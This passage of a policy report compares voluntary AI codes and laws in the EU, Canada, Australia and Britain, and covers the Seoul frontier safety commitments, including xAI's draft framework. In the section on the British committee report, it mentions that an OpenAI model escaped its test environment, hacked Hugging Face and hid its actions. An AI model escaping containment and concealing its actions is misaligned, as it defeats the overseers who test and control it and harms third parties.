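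*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several members of the committee objected, warning that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The fast-tracked drafts dealt mainly with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which the committee was finding hardest to agree on. These subjects also involve more than engineering, since the drafters of a standard on bias have to decide which differences between groups a company should measure and when a difference is too large.

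CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that anyone could still comment during the Enquiry. This reasonably answers the charge of secrecy. But they also said that if they skipped the Formal Vote, they would deal with Enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A consumer group could therefore point out a serious flaw, persuade everyone, and still see the flawed version published. The Commission could refuse to cite that version, but this would cause another delay.

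The shortcut had produced little by July 2026. According to Danish Standards, the drafts on bias and data quality had gone to the Commission but had not yet reached public consultation. Danish Standards expected the consultation to start in September, which left very little time to publish either standard by the end of the year.

### A worked example: quality management

The quality management standard has progressed furthest. Its draft number was prEN 18286, where "pr" marks a text that is not yet a standard. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system.

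For the company that ranks job applicants, this means writing down how it designs and tests its software, where its data comes from, how it deals with risks, and who is responsible for each task. It also needs procedures for monitoring how the software performs once customers use it and for reporting serious incidents. Many software companies already do some of this. The standard is supposed to define how much is enough to comply with the Act.

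CEN and CENELEC were about to open the Enquiry on the standard when they announced the fast track in October 2025. National standards bodies later approved the text in a Formal Vote, so this standard did not use the controversial shortcut of skipping that vote. It was published as EN 18286:2026 in summer 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. The applicant-ranking company could then buy the finished standard, but following it still brought no legal benefit.

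The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It was the first harmonised standard under the AI Act and came about 18 months after the original deadline. As of early December 2026, it seems to be the only one. The standard covers quality management, so a company that follows it gets no presumption that its data or risk management meets the Act's other requirements.

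The other standards were well behind in July 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation over, comments under review |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In public consultation |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public consultation |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In public consultation |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | In public consultation |
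| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, before consultation |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, before consultation |

In its October update, the European Parliamentary Research Service described everything except the quality standard as still under development.

### The law waits for the standards

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It presented the package as part of a wider effort to strengthen competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden (European Commission, 2025), so the missing standards were only one reason for the proposal. National governments were also late setting up the authorities that would supervise companies.

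The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, approved the changes in mid-2026. The duties now apply to standalone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The Commission originally wanted the duties to start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The final amendment uses fixed dates instead. This was probably the better choice, because under the original plan companies would have had to follow a standards committee's progress to find out when the law applied to them.

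The best argument for the delay is that, without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant, pay lawyers and auditors to confirm it, and possibly redo the work when the standard came out. Small companies would have found this hardest. National authorities would also have had to judge many different methods. Even the quality standard would have come 11 weeks too late for the original date.

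Critics disagree about what is wrong with the amendment. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment left them largely unchanged. In Raposo's words, Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". People who want stronger protection object to the delay itself, because a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the Act originally promised by then. Companies that prepared on time have also spent money earlier than competitors that waited.

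The delay also sets an awkward precedent, because if a missing standard can postpone a law, a company that dislikes the law has a reason to prolong the drafting. There is no good evidence that anyone on the AI committee did this deliberately, though outsiders can't easily check. The late start and inexperienced drafters could explain the delay on their own.

### Who is in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, had been trying to find out who was writing the standards. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the group argued that the technology industry dominated the work. It complained to the Ombudsman that July. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of the experts' employers, make consultants name their clients, and release the committee's minutes and working documents.

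The Commission said it did not have the information. Its officials attend meetings as observers, but the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. The Commission pointed to a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

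The survey doesn't fully resolve the complaint because it counts people, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting while an academic attends when time allows. "Independent" experts may also include consultants with industry clients, which is why the group wanted those clients named. But the Commission is right that companies have to use the standards and that industry has much of the necessary technical knowledge.

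The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had called these "significant issues" in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

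Anjinho's suggestions are themselves soft law, since the Commission can decline to follow them. If it follows them, researchers might eventually see which disagreements delayed a draft and who was on each side.

### A proposal to give interim texts legal weight

In October 2026 the Commission also published a draft regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. Writing for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) said in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the old system had adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

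The Commission hopes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can issue "common specifications", technical rules it adopts itself when suitable standards are not available. Companies could also use interim outputs from the standards process to support a claim that they comply with a law.

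That last change would matter a good deal for unfinished codes, because a draft harmonised standard currently has no legal effect. If the proposal passes, a company might get some legal credit for following an intermediate version, which would give it a reason to start early. The benefit would depend on what counts as an interim output and how much credit it brings. A company that follows an early version could still have to redo its work, and drafters might feel less urgency if their unfinished text was already usable. The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so it is unlikely to help with the current AI standards.

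### The code for general-purpose models

The code of practice began later than the standards but finished sooner. The Commission's AI Office organised the work, and nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, while the participants commented on it. The first draft came out in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025.

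The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The drafters missed this date, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for nearly all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few companies whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, such as the risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies that sign this chapter agree to write a safety and security framework, assess their models against it, and report serious incidents.

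Roughly two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI, which has its own safety framework, signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

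Both companies must still comply with the law despite their refusals. Meta has to show by other means that it meets all the duties that apply to its models, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. They can choose their own methods but have to persuade the Commission that those methods are adequate.

Copyright was a point of conflict, as it had been in Britain's abandoned talks. The EU could finish its code partly because its opt-out rule for data mining had already settled when developers needed permission. The drafters only had to work out how developers should respect an opt-out.

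Even after the code was finished, one of its commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, was unclear enough that the European Commission published a legal analysis of it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, in October 2026. The analysis separates four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An engineer who runs a dangerous-capability test and the executive who decides whether to release the model should not be able to blame each other for a failure. The analysis also includes a checklist for companies and uses the methods lawyers apply to legislation, which is unusually careful treatment for a voluntary text.

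### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus did not postpone this date. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

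So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to a news report summarized in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It does not appear to have fined a model developer by early December 2026.

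These requests came within four months of the new powers, which is reasonably fast for a regulator with a new law. Both companies had signed the code, but the Commission still questioned them. Signing may have made the questions easier to ask, because the Commission can compare a signatory's conduct with specific measures the company agreed to follow.

In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market, if the answers are inadequate. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results. The G7's Hiroshima reporting scheme has the same weakness, but the Commission, unlike the OECD, has the legal power to investigate.

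It is too early to tell how much safer the code has made any model. Several signatories had already published frontier safety frameworks before the code was finished. Those frameworks probably influenced the code to some extent, and the code probably influenced later versions of them. Meta is a useful comparison because it did not sign but must meet the same law. If its testing and reporting turn out to be much like the signatories', the law probably affects their practices more than the code does.

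### Using drafts before they were final

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used the code before it was finished. It had written a template safety framework for developers to adapt, and it produced a version based on the code's third draft. That draft, from March 2025, was already detailed enough for outsiders to turn into a working document for a company.

METR's template is better evidence that a draft had influence than similar conduct by a developer would be, because METR identified its source. But METR is an evaluator, and a template on its website does not show that any developer used it. The third draft was not the final text, so a company that adopted the template that spring would have had to check it again in July.

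The clearest sign of early use of the standards is legal advice. In November 2025 the law firm CMS told clients to work on measures they would probably need under any version, such as data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing. It told them to expect late changes to the fast-tracked drafts, but said a company with these measures in place would need only small adjustments. The advice is sensible, and it means following a draft's general direction more than its exact clauses.

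Named companies that describe rebuilding their procedures around one of the drafts are harder to find. Some probably did so, especially companies whose employees were on the committee and knew what was coming. They could have gained a head start over smaller competitors, which had to wait for the public Enquiry. But they would have little reason to advertise this, since following a draft brings no presumption of conformity.

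### What the deadline changed

Both drafting groups missed a deadline in the spring of 2025, with very different consequences. Developers of general-purpose models knew that their duties would begin on 2 August whether or not there was a code. The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by then. A developer that held out for a weaker text therefore risked having to comply without a code or under the Commission's own rules, a risk that Britain's negotiators had not faced.

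The standards committee had a weaker incentive to finish. The Act let the Commission write common specifications for high-risk systems if the standards failed, but in February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning to. It had already proposed to postpone the duties for those systems, which in effect gave more time to the companies and experts who could not agree.

The deadline explains only part of the difference, because the code was also easier to write. Its chairs could settle a disagreement by choosing a wording, while the standards committee needed broad agreement among national delegations. The code was for a fairly small group of companies that make similar products, whereas the standards have to work for recruitment software, medical devices and many other systems, with requirements precise enough to test.

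A deadline is useful only if companies believe it. CMS saw "no firm sign of a broad delay" on 13 November 2025, and six days later the Commission proposed one. A client that had hurried to be ready for August 2026 was then 16 months early. Some companies may prepare more slowly for December 2027 in case the date moves again. They have less excuse to wait this time on quality management, because the final standard is already available.

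## Voluntary arrangements that outlasted the laws meant to replace them: Canada, Australia and Britain

The EU passed a law and then waited for the voluntary texts that would explain it. Canada, Australia and Britain instead set up voluntary arrangements fairly quickly and planned to follow them with laws, but none of the three countries has passed one. Australia later replaced its voluntary standard, while Canada's code and Britain's arrangement for testing new models are still in place.

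Critics of soft law would say that voluntary codes usually outlast the laws meant to replace them, because a code makes a law seem less urgent. The three cases partly support that argument, but less than one might expect.

### Canada's bridge to a law

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have applied to private-sector AI, mainly "high-impact" systems that could affect people's health, safety or rights. After ChatGPT came out five months later, officials wanted something in place for generative AI sooner than Parliament could pass the act. They consulted on a voluntary code in the summer of 2023 and published it on 27 September. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called it "a critical bridge" to when the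 act would come into force.

The code has six intended outcomes:

- **Accountability:** a company has a risk management system that suits the scale and impact of its work.
- **Safety:** it assesses the risks of a system, including malicious use, and reduces them before release.
- **Fairness and equity:** it tests for bias at each stage of development and use.
- **Transparency:** it publishes enough for consumers to choose sensibly and for experts to judge whether it has dealt with the risks, and it makes AI-generated content identifiable.
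- **Human oversight and monitoring:** it watches how people use the system after release and acts on incidents.
- **Validity and robustness:** it checks that the system works as intended and can withstand attacks.

A signatory's duties depend on its role. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing that prepared the minister for questions in Parliament, distinguishes developers from "managers", the firms that operate a system. If a bank runs a customer service chatbot on another company's model, the developer should look for possible harms before releasing each new version, and the bank should watch for misuse afterwards. If customers start using the chatbot to write scam messages, the two should cooperate so that whichever can fix the problem does so.

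This division of labour is sensible, but it also lets companies sign without having built a model, and many signatories have not built one.

### Who signed, and who checks

According to the November 2024 briefing, the code had more than 30 signatories, including Mastercard, the telecommunications company TELUS and Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models. By March 2025 it had 46. The newest six were the bank CIBC, the chipmaker Intel and four smaller firms, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025).

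Of the signatories, Cohere comes closest to being a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose models prompted the government to write the code, do not appear to have signed it, so its commitments do not bind them. Their absence is a little surprising, because the code's commitments are much the same as those in the G7's Hiroshima code, on which most of them have reported. They may have preferred one international text to several national ones, or seen little to gain from a code aimed at Canadian firms.

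The growing list is evidence only that companies signed, though officials described it in the briefing as "a testament to Canadian firms commitment to implementing responsible AI". Neither the briefing nor the two press releases mentions anyone who checks what signatories do. The code recommends outside audits for some systems, but not that companies publish the results or send them to the government, so outsiders cannot find out what signatories have changed. By contrast, officials check performance under Canada's environmental codes, and the Hiroshima scheme at least publishes companies' descriptions of their own practices.

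### After the act died

Bill C-27 was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. Unfinished government bills lapse at the end of a session, so the act lapsed.

The press release about the 46 signatories came out two months later and also announced a guide to help managers of AI systems apply the code. It did not mention the act, and the government no longer described the code as a bridge but in effect treated it as the policy.

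The list of signatories then grew, though companies should have lost interest if they had signed mainly because they feared legislation. This is fairly weak evidence against the "shadow of hierarchy", because the newest signatories may have decided before January, and signing requires very little of them. Whether companies kept paying for things like outside audits would be better evidence, but nobody publishes that information.

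A new government under Mark Carney won the April 2025 election. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would not bring back the old act as a whole, and he put more emphasis on getting businesses to use AI. As of early December 2026, Canada does not appear to have passed a general federal law on AI safety. The code still seems to be open to signatories, with no successor or end date.

### Australia drops both the standard and the law

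Australia's plan was more orderly. On 5 September 2024 the industry department published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as keeping records, testing systems before and after release, and giving people a way to challenge decisions that affect them. On the same day it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Nine were nearly identical to the voluntary ones. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to consult the people a company's systems affect, which the proposal replaced with a requirement that companies assess and certify their own compliance. A company that followed the standard would have done most of the preparation for the law.

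Australia did not make the mandatory guardrails law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on them until the government had reviewed the gaps in existing law. That October the National AI Centre, part of the industry department, replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which has six practices and is easier for small companies to use. In its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, the government left out the mandatory guardrails, relied on existing laws and regulators, and promised an AI safety institute.

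The voluntary standard lasted about 13 months under its own name. Much of its content survives in the new guidance, so companies that adopted it early did not waste their effort. But they lost the promised head start on competitors, which would have had to catch up once the rules became binding.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain has an access agreement rather than a code of practice. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let government experts test new models before release. British experts at the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, look for dangerous capabilities and ways around a model's safeguards. The company decides what to do about the findings.

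The institute has used this access to find dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Several other national institutes now use Inspect, its free software for running tests. Developers also benefit, since they get skilled testing without paying for it.

Before the July 2024 general election, a House of Commons committee was already concerned about reports that the institute could not get some developers' models before release, according to Computer Weekly.

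Labour went into that election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, the government's programme for the new Parliament. In remarks quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said that Labour would put the existing voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and require frontier developers to release their safety data. Officials then began work on a bill, which the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* describes as being about the public-safety risks of frontier AI.

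By October 2026, the government had introduced no legislation to carry out the promise, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). A different law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power.

Politics was also an obstacle. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and immediately divided technology policy among several parts of government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He abolished the technology department, and in September ministers admitted that some of its work had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

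By then the promise had lapsed in practice, though no minister seems to have cancelled it formally. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), offered only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan reasoned that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

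That is a poor argument against this bill. Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit, but training itself is not banned. More importantly, the institute tests models that companies have built abroad, mostly in the United States, so even a complete ban on training frontier models in Britain would not give it access to them.

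### Seventeen days without access

The day after Narayan's letter, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The problem may have begun earlier, because Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

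The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with Britain before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two reports.

The interruption was short, and there is no public evidence that a dangerous model went undetected because of it. But the companies had broken no British law, and the institute could only wait for another government to reconsider.

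A statute would have been of limited help. Britain could have fined a developer that refused access, or stopped it from selling the model in the country. But an American developer would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the US government, and most would probably have put the US request first. A law would still have given companies a reason to resist that request, and given British ministers more than goodwill to negotiate with.

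### What the institute cannot demand

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, is the most thorough official account of what the voluntary arrangement leaves out. The cross-party House of Commons committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety.

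The last of these gaps, the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment, is probably the most serious. If the institute's testers found, a week before release, that a model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus, the company's own team could read the same results and decide that its safeguards were good enough. The institute could argue, but it couldn't delay the release. Even a legal right of access would not change this, which is why the committee listed it as a separate gap.

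It identified ten gaps in all. Some would affect the institute's work. Britain has no agreed definition of an acceptable risk, so testers have no official standard to measure a model against. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release or let anyone verify their claims. There are also few safeguards for irreversible releases, a particular problem with open-weight models. The remaining gaps include liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers.

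The committee also wanted controls on training and on how companies use models internally before releasing them. An agreement to test models before public release does little about accidents that happen during the developer's own testing. In the summer of 2026, as Rough describes, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during an internal evaluation, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what it had done.

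The government has not accepted the case for a new law. On 30 November Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He set out four principles, including transparency and independent verification, but did not confirm any legislation, according to Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026). Burnham has also promised a "new global code" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the institute "maintains strong relationships" with developers and continues to test the most capable models before deployment. The minister added that the institute would soon publish details of new international technical standards (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

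Britain is therefore responding to criticism of one voluntary arrangement partly by working on others. These may be useful, especially because most frontier developers are outside British jurisdiction. But neither a global code nor a technical standard would by itself give the institute the powers the committee found it lacked.

### The argument that codes delay laws

People have long suspected that companies use voluntary codes to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) turned this suspicion into a formal economic model. It starts from the observation that the public has to organize, gather evidence and lobby legislators to get a law passed. People will do this only if the law's benefits would outweigh the time and money the campaign takes.

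In the model, a company first decides how far to restrain itself. The public then decides whether to campaign. If it does, both sides try to influence the legislature, which sets the rule.

A hypothetical example shows why the company might act voluntarily. Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. Without a code, the public campaigns and ends up with 70. If the company adopts a code worth 72, the law would add only 28, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. The company also gains if the code costs it less than the law and the fight over it would have. If a campaign cost 80, a code worth just 21 would be enough to prevent it. The company can therefore offer a weaker code when it is harder for the public to organize.

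In the example, the public is slightly better off with the code, getting 72 instead of 70, so the result is less damning for voluntary codes than critics usually suggest. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off, because both sides save the cost of the political fight.

But this result depends on the public knowing what the code is worth. If people believe a code is worth 72 when it is worth 10, the company has avoided a law in exchange for very little, and the public is worse off. Critics of AI codes worry about this situation, which is most likely where nobody checks compliance. Canada's code fits that description well. Britain's arrangement fits it less well, since government experts see the models for themselves, although the public sees little of what they find.

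Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also tested part of their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. Companies cut their releases more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that the threat of regulation makes companies restrain themselves. The test does not show that this restraint prevented a law, but the European environmental agreements that Heritier and Eckert studied did prevent legislation.

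### The reply that codes prepare the way

Defenders of voluntary codes expect them to make later legislation easier. A company that already keeps risk records and tests its models has less to lose from a law that requires both, and may even want the law so that its competitors have to spend the same money. Officials also learn which practices work before they write them into law, where mistakes are harder to fix.

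All three countries designed their voluntary arrangements with legislation in mind. Canada's code follows the same six principles as the paper that explained its planned act. Nine of Australia's voluntary guardrails nearly matched the proposed mandatory rules. In Britain, Kyle wanted to give legal force to an existing practice.

The British institute is the best evidence for this view. It has three years of experience, specialist staff and its own testing software, so a future regulator would not have to start from nothing. An institute with legal powers but no experience might have been much less useful in 2023. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to avoid annoying them, and it might find it hard to stop doing so if it later became a regulator.

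None of the three planned laws was passed, so these cases can show that the codes built up some expertise, but not that they made it easier to pass a law.

### Did the codes stop the laws?

If the delay argument is right, the companies with the most to lose from a law should have embraced the voluntary alternative, and politicians should have cited it when they gave up on legislation.

Canada fits this pattern badly. The largest developers ignored the code. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised it, but as part of "building a regulatory framework", and the government kept saying that a law would follow. The bill was already in committee when the code came out. The code may still have reduced the pressure on Parliament over the next 15 months. The 2024 briefing, for example, gave the minister the code as an answer to a question about reassuring the public. But the bill had a simpler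 problem. It tied AI to a contested reform of privacy law, and a change of prime minister ended the session before either had passed.

Australia offers even less support. The government had already replaced the voluntary standard when it argued that existing laws were a better starting point. It didn't argue that the standard was working so well that a law was unnecessary. Companies that disliked the mandatory guardrails didn't need the standard to make their case, because the Productivity Commission was making a similar one on economic grounds.

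Britain fits this pattern most closely. Developers gave the institute access that was fairly easy for them to provide, and ministers still mention the institute's good relationships with developers when members of Parliament ask about controls. But Narayan attributed the absence of a bill to copyright and a lack of data centres, not to the success of voluntary testing.

American pressure probably explains more of what happened in Britain. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill because they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told Parliament in oral evidence that Britain is "very constrained" to work with the United States, which Hall described as "totally against any regulation". The request to withhold models showed how much Britain's testing depends on Washington, which gives ministers another reason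 to be careful.

Canada's act died two weeks before President Trump took office, so his trade policy can't have been the cause. It may help explain why nobody revived the act, since Canada gave up a planned tax on digital services in June 2025 to restart trade talks. Australia dropped its mandatory guardrails a few months after Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The threat may have contributed, but the domestic argument about productivity would probably have been enough to end them.

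India had no published voluntary code that could have weakened the case for a law, yet its government decided against a separate AI law in November 2025. Governments with and without voluntary codes were losing enthusiasm for AI legislation around that time, so it is hard to blame the codes for much of the change.

The codes may have made it easier for governments to do without these laws, though they probably did not cause the bills to fail. A minister can more easily defend dropping a bill by pointing to a list of 46 signatories or a respected testing institute. This would be difficult to prove from public statements, since few ministers would admit it.

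Britain may soon provide a clearer test. The government normally replies to a committee report within two months, so its response to *Guardrails for growth* should come around January 2027. If the government refuses to give the institute a legal right of access on the grounds that companies already cooperate, critics will have the direct evidence they have mostly lacked.

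## The Seoul commitments: safety frameworks promised, drafted and missed

Britain's institute cannot stop a release, so developers' own rules matter a great deal. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea got 16 companies to promise to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework is a company's own policy for assessing severe risks from its models and responding when a model reaches a set level of danger.

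Four more companies signed the commitments later. By December 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only a draft by the deadline, and the draft did not apply to any model it was then building. Governments also promised at Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds, but they do not appear to have produced any.

### What the companies promised

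*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, has eight numbered commitments. The most important deal with thresholds, the points at which a company would consider a severe risk intolerable.

For example, a company might worry that its next model could help an untrained person make a nerve agent. Under the commitments, it decides how much help would be intolerable and explains how it chose that limit. It tests how close the model is to the limit before release and, where appropriate, during training. It sets out in advance which safeguards it would add and what it would do if the model reached the limit anyway. The company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the limit.

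Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, calls this kind of rule an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. He argues that people can support such a rule without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent, according to the summary in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Voluntary versions could also serve as prototypes for regulation.

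The commitments give companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, consults its home government "as appropriate", and can withhold sensitive commercial information. Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. But some requirements are firmer. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a company that changes its approach has to do so openly and explain why.

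### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The evaluator METR maintains a list of the published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is undated, but it matches the organization's count for December 2025:

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
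| A more limited document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on the user's own device. Zhang and colleagues don't count those two among the eight of twenty signatories they conclude broke their promise, which include all three Chinese signatories. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar domestic safety commitments in December 2024. But in a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

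The exact number of companies that met the February 2025 deadline is harder to determine, but at most eleven had a finished framework by then. Only twelve had one by December, and xAI's was still a draft in February. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test by checking every component of the commitments. It found that most of the original 16 signatories had fallen short, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

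No one seems to have published a full count for December 2026. Some of the companies without a published framework may have a private one. Mistral AI, for example, signed the EU code, under which developers of the most powerful models send their frameworks to the Commission.

Publication is also a fairly generous test, because a company can publish a framework and still leave out the hardest part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down what they promised at Seoul.

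### xAI's draft and the missed deadline

xAI dated its draft 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. In the xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) text, the company covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control over a model. It said the framework would apply to "future models not currently in development".

Because of that phrase, xAI could release new models for several months without the draft applying to any of them. In a later disclosure about its training data, xAI reported that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had begun training around September 2024. The first model listed there that began training after the draft was Grok 4.1, around May 2025.

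The draft also left the thresholds blank. For a test of practical virology skills, xAI wrote "X%" and offered 15% as an example. In the same table, it noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1% and that the best models had already reached 35.4%. The draft did not make clear whether the limit applied to what a model can do or to what it will answer once safeguards are in place. A 15% limit would have been much stricter in the first case.

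xAI promised an updated version within three months, which made the deadline 10 May. It missed that date, as Dataconomy reported, citing the Midas Project. The company had reissued the draft on 20 February with the same promise, but even counting from then, it was late.

In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still recommended that xAI strengthen its draft. That month xAI released Grok 4 without any safety reports, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The release illustrates how little an unfinished framework can require. It did not clearly break the draft, which excluded the model and in any case said only that xAI "may publish" test results.

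### Three more versions

xAI finished its framework on 20 August 2025 and has replaced it twice since then:

| Version | Models covered | Numerical limits for release | Legislation it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Future models only | Blanks with examples | None |
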